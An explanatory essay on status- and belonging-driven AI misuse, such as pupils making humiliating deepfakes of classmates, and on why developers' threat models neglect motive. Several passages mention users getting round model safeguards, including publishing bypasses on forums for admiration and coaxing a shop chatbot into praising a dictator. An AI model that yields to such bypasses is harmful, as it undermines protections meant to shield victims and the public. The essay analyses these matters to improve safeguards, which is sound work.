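# Social and status motives behind AI misuse, and why threat models neglect them

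## What does it mean to misuse AI for status or belonging?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people or to break the system's rules. Fraudsters misuse AI for money, and a terrorist might misuse it to kill. Others misuse it to get a laugh, win admiration or keep their place in a group, and it can take very little for this to happen. Suppose that on a Sunday evening a fifteen-year-old uses an image app to turn a classmate's photo into a picture of her sobbing on the canteen floor. He posts it in a group chat with eleven friends. Four send laughing faces, one asks for another, and he makes three more that night. By Monday the pictures have reached pupils outside the chat, and the classmate stays at home.

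The pupil wants the replies; he makes no money from the pictures, and they don't further any plan of his. His eleven friends are his audience, meaning the people whose reaction rewards the act. For someone else, the audience might be a forum or the general public. He is also a lone actor because he has no accomplices, even though he is in constant touch with friends while he acts.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, includes teachers' accounts of pupils using sexual deepfakes to humiliate peers, retaliate after a rejection and pressure other pupils into complying with demands. These deepfakes were sexual images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI without those people's consent.

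### What a threat model contains

A full threat model describes who might cause a harm, their motive, ability and opportunity, the steps that lead to the harm, and the harm itself. In the invented case, the actor is a teenager and his motive is to make his friends laugh. The only ability he needs is using a phone app. He has the opportunity because he can get a photo, an app that will alter it and a chat to post the result in. The steps are copying the photo, generating the altered image and posting it, after which other pupils forward it. The harm is the classmate's distress and the damage to her reputation.

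Published threat models have different components. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, a "threat profile" consists of the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the help a model gives with each task, and the harm. The developer considers malicious actors' possible motives one step later, when estimating how likely the harm is, along with how willing and able those actors are and how many exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses an actor, a target and a "vector", the sequence of events that turns a threat into a harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders earlier access to AI, lists motives and incentives among the things a cyber threat model should estimate.

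Some writers use "threat model" more narrowly. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), it means an assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, which would exclude anything the pupil does. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute takes a broader view of misuse, and counts intimate images made without consent alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A threat model helps people choose safeguards, which are measures that prevent misuse or limit its harm, from a model's refusals to laws. The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to write down what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which threat actors are being considered and what is assumed about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers look for the most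 plausible pathways to severe harm and work out which model capabilities those pathways need. If a model has those capabilities, the company trains it to refuse, monitors its use or restricts access to vetted users.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a "novice actor" as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts a "misuse attempt" only once such a person has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It then combines a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time with the amount of time novices are willing to spend. A safeguard reduces risk if it makes success take longer than most novices will keep trying. This is a sensible way to reason about someone building a weapon, but the pupil spent only an evening on his project, so he falls outside the calculation.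 A developer who used it to tune safeguards would learn almost nothing about how to stop him.

Motive may matter to a defender even though a refusal blocks a joker and a thief alike. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) recounts that the chip maker Intel deliberately left motive out of the classification of attackers it published in 2007, because the team behind it thought that an attacker's wish for fame or money would not change the defence. They changed their minds after using it. According to Casey, profit-driven criminals mostly take what they can easily turn into cash, whereas people who seek notoriety pass over anything that will not bring them attention. A spy may work quietly for years, while a vandal out for kicks attacks hard and soon loses interest. These are an experienced security team's judgements, not measurements, and they concern company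 networks. Still, a defender would also want to know which targets the pupil will pick and how long he will keep going.

### Practical goals, status and belonging

An instrumental motive is a wish for a result beyond the act and its audience, such as money, a death or a change of policy. A social motive is a wish for a reaction from other people, such as laughter, acceptance or fear. A status motive, one kind of social motive, is a wish for higher standing in a group.

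Psychologists distinguish status, which involves standing out, from belonging, which involves fitting in and which they often call inclusion. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) defines status as being respected and admired, and inclusion as being liked and accepted. *Desperately Seeking Status* calls status a "vertical" position and inclusion a "horizontal" one, and illustrates them with two characters from *The Simpsons*. Mr Burns has status but nobody likes him, while people like Homer Simpson well enough but don't look up to him.

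The desires for status and belonging tend to go together, but a person can have one without the other. In two studies with a total of 591 participants, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people with more narcissistic, manipulative or callous personalities generally wanted status and generally did not want inclusion, once the analysis held the other desire constant. In a group chat, then, one pupil may post a fake of a classmate to be the funniest person there, while another may do so because keeping quiet would mark him as an outsider, and the harm to the classmate is the same.

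*Be careful what you wish for* defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give. A bully who frightens a classmate into obedience gets deference that isn't voluntary, which Mahadevan and Jordan would call dominance. By the definitions above, the bully still has a social motive, because the classmate's fear is a reaction. He also has a status motive if he wants to impress onlookers.

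"For fun" is an especially ambiguous explanation, because it can describe a private pleasure or a social one. The *attack motivation* list in STIX, a standard format that security teams use to exchange information about cyber threats, separates notoriety from "personal satisfaction", which includes curiosity, thrill-seeking and amusement. The separation makes sense, since a person can laugh alone at a fake picture or enjoy the thrill of breaking a rule with nobody watching, but needs an audience to make other people laugh. Similar distinctions appear in general psychology. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* reproduces the psychologist Steven Reiss's list of sixteen basic motives, in which curiosity, status, vengeance and acceptance are separate entries.

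### Would the person do it in secret?

We can sort many cases by asking whether the person would still do it if nobody ever found out about the act or who did it. Hiding only the person's name isn't enough, because someone who posts anonymously on a forum still gets replies. If the app let the pupil make his picture but never show it to anyone, he would probably not bother, whereas a thief would be glad if nobody ever noticed the theft.

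Asking whether someone would still commit the act in total secrecy is more informative when the answer is no. Secrecy removes the risk of punishment along with the applause, so a person who then loses interest must have needed somebody's reaction. Usually he wanted the reaction for its own sake, but not always. An extortionist needs the victim to see the fake, and a terrorist who wants a change of policy needs the public to hear of the attack, so both would answer no even though their goals are practical. Asking whether they would be content to get the money or the policy without any reaction from anyone distinguishes them from people who want the reaction itself.

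A yes is harder to interpret, because the person's motive could be either instrumental or private. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a US survey in which a small but non-trivial number of adolescents reported making deepfake nudes of peers. Their reasons were arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. Peer pressure would no longer be a motive if the image had to stay secret, but arousal would. A person can keep such an image on a locked phone for private sexual use, and the test would then group him with thieves, although he wants no money and no result beyond the image itself. Curiosity about what an app can do raises the same difficulty.

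Revenge may or may not need an audience, depending on what the avenger wants. A pupil who wants the girl who rejected him to see the picture and suffer needs only her as his audience. If he only wants her to lose a scholarship, he can act in secret and still be satisfied.

The test can also fail when motives are mixed. Suppose the pupil is angry with his classmate and also wants laughs, and either motive would have been enough. He would still make the fake in secret, so the test would miss his wish for an audience. Casey handles mixed motives by giving each type of attacker one defining motive and allowing for others. People's own accounts of their motives can also be unreliable. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that groups grant less status to people who seem to want it, so someone seeking status has a reason to pass the act off as a joke. What the person did with the picture is better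 evidence: whether they posted it, where, and whether they made more after getting replies.

### Motive and number of people

Whether someone acts alone is a separate question from what they want. *STIX v2.1* (2025), a format published by the standards body OASIS, puts individuals, informal groups and formal organisations in different identity classes, none of which implies a motive. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of misuse.

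| | Practical goal | Audience reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | A fraudster writes scam messages with a chatbot and keeps the takings | A pupil makes a fake of a classmate for his group chat |
| **In a group** | A gang clones voices to extort money from families and splits the proceeds | Forum members make nude fakes at one another's request |

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) documents the forum example in its study of "nudification" (using AI to undress people in photos) on the anonymous forum 4chan, where some users post requests and others fulfil them. Placing it under audience reward takes some judgement. Those who fulfil requests presumably enjoy the thanks, but a few may be practising a skill or pleasing themselves, and many of those who ask may want the picture for private use.

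The same motive can occur in both rows. A text on an OASIS mailing list describes the "Sensationalist", an individual or small group that seeks notoriety and generally has no political goal. A group's members also don't have to share its motive. Casey and his colleagues were surprised by how much this mattered, since an organisation's aims determine the target but a member's own motive shapes what that member does. A young man might join the voice-cloning gang for the admiration of its older members and care little about his share of the money.

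Someone in the audience can also become an accomplice within a single evening. The friends who only sent laughing faces were an audience, but the one who asked for another picture had started to take part. If he had also supplied the photo, the pupil would no longer have been a lone actor.

The phrase "lone wolf" blurs these distinctions. Clymer and colleagues use it as a synonym for their novice actor, whom they define by experience and money without mentioning motive. Even so, readers can easily picture a loner with a plan and overlook one who wants to be noticed.

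### Low stakes for whom?

Low-stakes misuse is misuse in which the person expects to invest and risk little. Sexual deepfakes now fit that description. Earlier research found that a personalised sexual image generator needed at least twenty or so clear photos of the target, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that current techniques need only one. Some apps charge as little as six US cents per image. Teenagers may misjudge the risk, however. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that young people often make these images without fully understanding the consequences, and they can end up in serious legal trouble.

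The harm to victims bears no relation to the price of the images. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) describes a case at Lancaster Country Day School in which a male pupil used AI to make nude fakes of more than fifty female classmates, which caused severe emotional distress. At six cents apiece, one image of each of fifty people would cost three dollars. Such images can also spread beyond their intended audience, and each new round of sharing harms the victim again. Teachers in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* add that pupils may not report these incidents for fear that others will call them informers.

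Even a careful threat model can easily leave out this kind of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges psychological and reputational harm but, for simplicity, measures all harm in dollars. That is defensible for ransomware, but it would value the harm in the pupil's case at close to nothing.

Some people misuse AI for laughter, admiration or a place in a group. Do AI threat models wrongly assume a lone actor with a practical goal? If so, how should the safeguards and monitoring based on them change?

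## Whom do AI threat models have in mind, and why?

A close reading of AI developers' safety policies can partly test the charge that AI threat models assume a lone actor with a practical goal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve developers that have published a policy on extreme harms. These policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. To set such a threshold for misuse, a developer almost has to imagine someone the model would help, so the few words that describe this person are good evidence of whom the developer has in mind.

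### The people in the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science or engineering degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons, where the imagined user is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic also wants developers to guard against teams backed by powerful states and against their own employees, including the chief executive.

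OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI lists more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors as the harm associated with this threshold. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

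OpenAI may soon replace this version of its framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still used the framework to classify a new model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold for harm. It explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Its middle tier for weapons repeats the definition of a novice, while its middle tier for cyberattacks concerns help to "small organizations".

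The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes people only by their resources. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors" but does not specify their skill or number. The definition of the cyber threshold does not mention an actor.

By contrast, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, numbered NIST AI 800-1, do ask developers to think about motive.

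| Document | Skill | Resources | Number of people | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons thresholds | Basic technical background; recent PhDs for novel weapons | Millions of dollars for novel weapons | Individuals, groups, small teams | None given |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework thresholds | Novice; expert for novel weapons | None given | "Non-state actors" of any size | Only what "terror" implies |
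| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework tiers | Novice; expert for novel weapons | None given | Includes small organisations | None for weapons or cyberattacks; political aims under manipulation |
| Google, misuse thresholds | None given | Low to medium for weapons | None given | None given |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, draft guidelines | Developer estimates how able actors are | Part of the same estimate | Developer estimates how many actors exist | Developer considers possible motives |

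The "lone" part of the charge is mostly wrong. Anthropic mentions groups alongside individuals, and OpenAI's non-state actors could be one person or an organisation. In the threshold descriptions, though, a group differs from an individual mainly in having more skill and money. Three chemistry graduates who pool their savings to make a nerve agent fit these descriptions well. Suppose instead that forty people on a forum dare one another to get a chatbot to explain nerve agents. They have no common budget or plan, and most would deny being a group, but each wants to outdo the previous poster. The thresholds don't cover dares, rivalry or the embarrassment of backing out.

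It is too strong to say that threat models assume a practical goal, because the thresholds for weapons mostly don't specify a motive. The word "terror" does suggest a political purpose, and the Frontier Governance Framework mentions election interference and attempts to manipulate public opinion, which are practical goals by the definitions used here. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report notes that people without much funding do try to kill on a large scale, and that their motivations vary and are "sometimes unknown". That statement could cover someone who kills to be famous, but it doesn't address whether such a person would choose different targets, talk more beforehand or give up sooner.

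A fairer criticism is that these texts cover what misusers can do in some depth, but very little of what they want or how they influence one another. Whether this omission matters depends on how developers then test for dangerous abilities, because such a test needs someone or something to play the misuser.

### Who plays the misuser in a test?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages. Researchers first ask whether an AI system could serve a given malicious use at all (plausibility), which experts test by trying to provoke the behaviour themselves. They then ask how well it would serve (performance), using exams, experiments and cost estimates. Finally, they ask whether people really use it that way (observed use), drawing on companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases.

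Anthropic's weapons trial belongs to the performance stage. In the version Anthropic reported in February 2026, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and another group could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group's plans scored 25 per cent on average, against 42 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with the stronger Claude Opus 4.

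Anthropic expresses the uplift as a ratio, which came to 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, both below the 2.8 it had set as a signal for stronger protections. Every participant with Opus 4 made critical errors, but the company gave that model the stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report. Newer models as capable as Opus 4 get the stronger protections automatically, and Anthropic reserves the expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt.

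In a trial like this, participants plan a weapon because the experimenters assigned it, and they have two days to work on nothing else. This is a sensible design for measuring how much a model can help, since a participant who lost interest and quit would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model. But the result can't show who would start such a project unprompted, how soon they would drop it, or whether an admiring audience would keep them going.

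The other tests in the same report represent misusers even less. In one, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience played the misuser and questioned the models for three days. In the long virology tasks, the model itself works through the stages of obtaining a pathogen. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. These results are useful evidence of what a model knows, but the tests don't cover why a person would want that knowledge.

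Anthropic acknowledges a gap between such scores and real danger. It finds it hard to judge how much Claude would help a threat actor "carry out a complex project end-to-end over the course of months", partly because it is unsure about such people's characteristics and skills. This caution is reasonable for weapons, but it also suggests that the tests are meant to represent someone patient who works towards a finished product and has months to do it. The pupil who makes pictures for his group chat has none of these qualities. A two-day trial of making a humiliating picture would be pointless, because every participant would finish within minutes.

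The idea of uplift also assumes that the user has a practical goal. Goldstein and Sastry reason that if an AI system offers no advantage over other tools for the same task, bad actors are unlikely to choose it. They use this to criticise an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, since nobody had checked whether an ordinary search engine would have done as well. The reasoning is sound for a fraudster or a weapon-maker, who has no reason to use a worse tool.

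Someone who wants laughs may have a reason to use a chatbot even when it offers no uplift. Suppose a man coaxes a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot into praising a dictator and posts the screenshot. He could have typed the praise himself in five seconds. The chatbot is a slow and unreliable way to produce it, so by the uplift argument he should not have bothered. He used it because the joke depends on the shop's own chatbot having written the words.

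The uplift argument could still hold if the man's task were described as making strangers laugh, since a chatbot helps with that far more than a word processor does. Goldstein and Sastry's framework allows this, because an analyst can enter any malicious use into it. But the analyst then has to know what the man wants before deciding what to measure, so measuring uplift no longer avoids the question of motive.

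Goldstein and Sastry themselves warn that analysts tend to assume adversaries will misuse a system the way the analysts would. By their account, U.S. government analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide child sexual abuse material, among other things. The analysts misjudged both who would misuse the technology and for what. People who design evaluations are probably good at long projects, and they may expect the same of the people they are trying to stop. This last claim is a guess, since the encryption case shows only that experts can be wrong about intentions.

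### Why motive gets so little attention

Some of the likely reasons are on paper, and others are inference.

#### The severity bar

The best-documented reason is that developers deliberately reserve these frameworks for extreme harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) also says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

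The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion. The second dropped it because, OpenAI said, such risks did not fit the criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's earlier description of content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Even a harm that sounds grave can therefore fall outside the criteria. Manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's document on legal compliance, which proposes to address it mainly by monitoring after release.

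OpenAI's test for tracking a risk has five parts. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Finally, victims must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it.

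The school cases do surprisingly well on this test. The causal path from photo to app to group chat is clear, and a tester can easily measure whether a model will make such a picture. The victim feels the harm immediately, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Whether the harm is "net new" is debatable, because a cheap app need not run on a frontier model. The cases clearly fail on severity, since even the one with more than fifty victims falls far short of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

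Lowering the threshold would not by itself bring in the school cases. OpenAI's legal threshold of $1 billion is hundreds of times lower than the financial threshold in its Preparedness Framework, yet the school cases remain just as far outside it, because both documents define harm by deaths and financial damage. If a thousand schools had fifty victims each, fifty thousand pupils would be humiliated, possibly with no deaths and hardly any property damage. To include these cases, OpenAI would have to change which harms it counts. The legal threshold also applies to single incidents, while this kind of harm is spread across thousands of small ones.

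The April 2026 version of Google's safety framework added a lower tier, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the tier covers weapons, machine-learning research and misaligned AI, and Google leaves open whether to add more. Google already monitored all three areas, so the change lowers the threshold for harm without adding a new area.

Severity explains why the frameworks leave out the pupil, but not why they include so little about the motives of people whose intended harm is severe enough to be covered. A man who wants to poison a city's water to force a policy change and one who wants to do it for notoriety threaten the same number of lives, and both belong in a framework for extreme harm.

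#### What an evaluation can measure

OpenAI's requirement that capabilities be measurable may partly explain why its threat models neglect motives. The requirement is documented, but this effect is an inference. Evaluations measure models and not users' motives, so a team whose thresholds must correspond to test results will naturally write "can help a novice make a known pathogen" and not "will attract people who want to impress a forum". The team could still describe motives in the threat model behind the threshold. OpenAI already describes novices there, although inexperience is also a trait of the user and not the model.

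#### The difficulty of seeing intent

Intentions are hard to observe, but that doesn't fully explain why threat models neglect motives. Goldstein and Sastry write that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the actors' skills, resources and intentions, "which are difficult to ascertain". Developers are unsure about skills and resources too, as Anthropic admits, yet they assume an actor has a science degree or a few million dollars. They could assume a motive in the same way, for example by supposing an eighteen-year-old who wants credit on a forum and will give up after a weekend.

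One defence of neglecting motive is that it is hard to study. A laboratory can recruit people with science degrees, but it can't recruit people who sincerely want to commit mass murder, and it would be unethical to help them if it could. Goldstein and Sastry note that the most informative experiments would need the cooperation of bad actors. This defence is good for mass murder but weaker for milder social motives, since researchers could safely compare people who work on a harmless puzzle in private with people whose results appear on a leaderboard. The difficulty may explain why little is known about motive, but it is a poor reason for not writing down an assumption about it.

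#### Borrowed concepts

AI developers took many of their threat-modelling tools from computer security. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI threat models for cyberattacks often use three existing tools. The Cyber Kill Chain breaks an attack into successive steps. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. STRIDE sorts threats into six types, such as impersonating a user, tampering with data or making a service unavailable. The report also recommends stating what tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and how capable the different actors are, from novices to advanced groups.

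These tools describe how someone gets into a system. They are a poor fit for the pupil, who uses the app as its makers intended and does his damage in other people's minds. But borrowing from computer security can't fully explain why AI threat models neglect social motives, because that field also has vocabularies of motive, such as the STIX list and Intel's revised classification of attackers. AI developers didn't borrow those, perhaps because a list of motives is harder to turn into tasks for a model than a chain of attack steps.

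AI threat models may also have borrowed from counter-terrorism, though this is more speculative. OpenAI refers to terror and non-state actors, Goldstein and Sastry use terrorist groups as a running example, and one safety case uses "lone wolf" as another name for a novice. These shared terms are some evidence of shared assumptions, but AI researchers may just have used familiar words. Research on terrorism also covers groups and recognition at length, so threat models that borrowed from it more thoroughly would have included social motives.

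*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an influential early report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, set similar boundaries. According to Goldstein and Sastry's summary, it outlined threats to digital, physical and political security. Examples are cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and deception for political ends. A fake picture of a classmate could count as deception, but readers of these headings will think of computers, bodies and states before they think of a school.

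Threat models also depend on whom developers consult. Goldstein and Sastry point out that an assessment can only cover the misuses somebody has thought of, and they suggest consulting experts, past incidents, lists of risks and policymakers' concerns. For its weapons threat model, Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop. Those are sensible people to ask about pathogens, but others, such as head teachers, would have raised different problems.

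#### Separate teams and policies

The frameworks cover only part of each company's safety work. Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for concerns other than catastrophe. Google mentions a wider set of practices, and OpenAI mentions a "safety stack" for less severe harms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its Threat Intelligence team's cases, which range from influence operations to scams.

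The division of labour is therefore a fact, but that it causes the neglect is a plausible inference. The people who see ordinary abuse may know that much of it is done for show, while colleagues who write thresholds for biological weapons have little reason to ask them about it. On paper, information can pass between the two groups. Google lets the historical frequency of attempted misuse affect how strong its safeguards must be, and Goldstein and Sastry want observed use to inform the choice of what to test. It is unclear how much knowledge about motives is passed on in these ways, because attempts can be counted without anyone recording why people made them.

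The severity bar best explains why threat models leave out everyday abuse. They probably describe more dangerous people in little detail mainly because they focus on measuring AI models, and partly because the tools they borrow do too. The difficulty of seeing intent also contributes, but less than it first appears to.

### The case for leaving motive out

A developer can accept nearly all of this and still defend the frameworks. They state that they deal with extreme harm and refer readers elsewhere for the rest, so it would be unreasonable to criticise them for leaving out other harms. Attention is also scarce, and a biosecurity team that spends an hour on group chats has an hour less for pandemics.

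A better argument for leaving motive out of the frameworks is that, for the risks they cover, the same safeguard can work against people with different motives. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that monitor the text going into and out of a model, to block information that someone would need for a chemical or biological weapon. The classifiers work the same way against a fanatic, an extortionist and a teenager showing off. On this view, the omission is a strength, because a developer who guessed at motives might guess wrong, as the analysts of the 1980s did, and fail to guard against somebody unexpected.

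A little arithmetic shows when this argument works. Write the expected harm from one kind of misuse as

expected harm = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*

where *N* is the number of people who could try, *a* the share of them who do, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm done by each success. A capability limit lowers *s*. Motive mainly affects *a*, although it can also alter *s*, through persistence, and *h*, through the choice of victim.

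The first example is a weapon, and the numbers are invented. If a million people could try to use it and one in 100,000 does, there are ten attempts. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. A safeguard that makes success ten times less likely lowers this to 0.001. If imitation then doubles the number of attempts, the expected number rises to 0.002, still far below the original 0.01. If the safeguard could hold the chance of success, *s*, at zero, the number of people who tried and their reasons would make no difference. For pathogens, this is a persuasive defence of leaving motives out of threat models.

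Suppose a million pupils have an app that can make humiliating pictures of other people, and one in a hundred uses it that way. Nearly every attempt succeeds, so they make about 10,000 pictures. One company's refusals barely lower the success rate, *s*, while other apps will make the pictures. Halving the share of pupils who try, *a*, would prevent about 5,000. When almost everyone who tries will succeed, prevention depends mostly on reducing the number who want to try, and that number depends on motive.

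The two cases differ in the capability involved. Few people can make a pathogen, and most users lose nothing when a developer blocks the relevant instructions. The ability to alter a photo of a person is common, and the same app needs it to remove red eyes or add a party hat. A threshold for that ability would have been crossed years ago and would not help a developer decide whom to stop.

The same problem affects Google's reasoning about other companies' models. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add little risk. That is fair for one company's decision about one model. But if every maker of image apps reasoned this way about sexual deepfakes, each could truthfully say that the others' apps were already available, and the harm would continue undiminished.

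Even for weapons, the defence depends on *s* staying low when many people attack the safeguard for different reasons. Anthropic wants developers to show that users can't reliably and sustainably get round the protections. Someone with no interest in weapons may find a bypass and publish it on a forum to win applause, and a person with worse intentions can then use it without the finder's skill. These two people have never met and want different things, so a description of the dangerous user as a novice or small team leaves this case out. Anthropic's practice is better than its description here, because the company searches for widely available bypasses that work across many requests and pays outsiders to report them, in effect offering skilled forum members a different reward. But a threat model that included people who break safeguards for admiration would help a developer predict how many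 will try and where they will publish.

The claim that other policies cover the rest also needs checking. A rule may forbid sexual deepfakes without any account of who makes them, for whom, and what would discourage them. Moderators can use such a rule to decide what to remove, but to design something that stops the pupil before he posts, a company needs to know that he is making the picture for eleven friends. That kind of knowledge is part of threat modeling, wherever the company keeps it.

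### Threat models for harassment

Analysts could extend threat modelling to harassment without creating a new discipline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute already intends its threat profile to cover intimate images made without consent. Goldstein and Sastry include using a general-purpose model to produce hate speech among the malicious uses their framework can assess. They leave out systems built for one narrow harmful task, which seems to exclude apps made only to undress people in photos, but an analyst could apply the same three questions to those apps without much trouble.

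For the pupil's picture, testers can establish plausibility in an afternoon by checking whether the app can turn a single photo into a believable scene of a classmate sobbing. Performance depends partly on price, speed and realism, but also on whether the picture gets a reaction, which weapons tests never need to measure. A crude fake that makes the chat laugh is therefore more successful than a flawless one that everyone ignores. Testers who graded only realism would misjudge the risk, and might dismiss an older or clumsier app that works well for ridicule.

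For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry ask about the application, the actor and the frequency. A threat model for harassment would also cover who receives the picture and what they do with it. The app's maker might see a request for a picture of a crying girl and have no way to tell whether it is for a cruel joke or a school play. Goldstein and Sastry describe the same problem with propaganda, where a single output often looks harmless until someone finds out how it spread. With school harassment, pupils, parents and teachers have most of the missing information, so a developer who wanted a realistic threat model would have to ask them.

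## Why do people troll and harass in groups?

A pupil who posts a fake picture of his classmate may be unusually cruel, or he may be an ordinary boy who is copying what he sees, feels that she deserved it, or wants more status among his friends. Researchers have developed a version of each explanation, mostly by studying internet trolls, commenters on a news site, school bullies and young offenders who had no generative AI. The explanations matter to a threat model because each implies a different set of likely perpetrators.

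### Cruel people or ordinary people?

*Trolls just want to have fun* (Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus, 2014) defines trolling as deceptive, destructive or disruptive behaviour online "with no apparent instrumental purpose". The researchers surveyed 1,215 people about their online habits and four unpleasant traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and everyday sadism (the tendency to enjoy hurting others).

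In the first of two surveys, 5.6 per cent of respondents picked trolling as what they most enjoyed doing in comment sections, and this group had the highest scores on all four traits. In the second, respondents rated four statements about trolling, including one about sending people to shock websites "for the lulz", meaning for laughs at their expense. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with sadism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy had the next highest correlation, at 0.55, but added little once the analysis accounted for sadism.

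Narcissism had a correlation of only 0.18 with trolling. This counts somewhat against the idea that trolls want admiration, since Mahadevan and Jordan found that narcissistic people generally do want it. Sadists also have a social motive, because they need to see the victim's distress, but they don't need admiration.

The 0.68 figure probably overstates the link with sadism. One of the four trolling statements is about the satisfaction of corrupting something beautiful and pure, and the sadism questionnaire has an item about enjoying jokes at others' expense. Someone who agrees with one may well agree with the other, whatever they do online. Respondents also described themselves only once, so the surveys can't show whether sadism came before the trolling.

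Later studies had similar findings. Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues (2018) found that both trolls and sadists enjoyed harm and played it down. In one of their studies, people reacted to images of physical and emotional suffering, as Buckels describes in SPSP's *Probing sadistic minds internet trolls*. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Constructing the cyber-troll* (2021) summarises separate research in which psychopathy and sadism again predicted trolling, while people who readily shared others' feelings trolled less.

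Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether ordinary people would troll if they were in a bad mood and saw others doing it. They paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then comment on a news article. Some got an easy quiz and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The others got a very hard one, averaged 1.9, and learned that they had done worse than most people. Participants then saw a discussion that opened with either three troll comments or three mild ones.

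Two raters judged the new comments without knowing which quiz or opening each commenter had seen. After an easy quiz and a mild opening, 35 per cent of comments counted as trolling. A hard quiz or a nasty opening alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68 per cent.

The same researchers analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. People with no previous record wrote 26 per cent of the comments that other users flagged as abusive. A statistical model predicted flagged comments better from the discussion and the user's mood than from the user's history of trolling.

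The two accounts predict different results if a website bans its worst users. If a few sadists do most of the trolling, the site should become civil, but if mood and example are to blame, new trolls will keep appearing among people with clean records. The CNN figures partly support both accounts, because 26 per cent of flagged comments came from people with no record and the other 74 per cent came from people who already had one.

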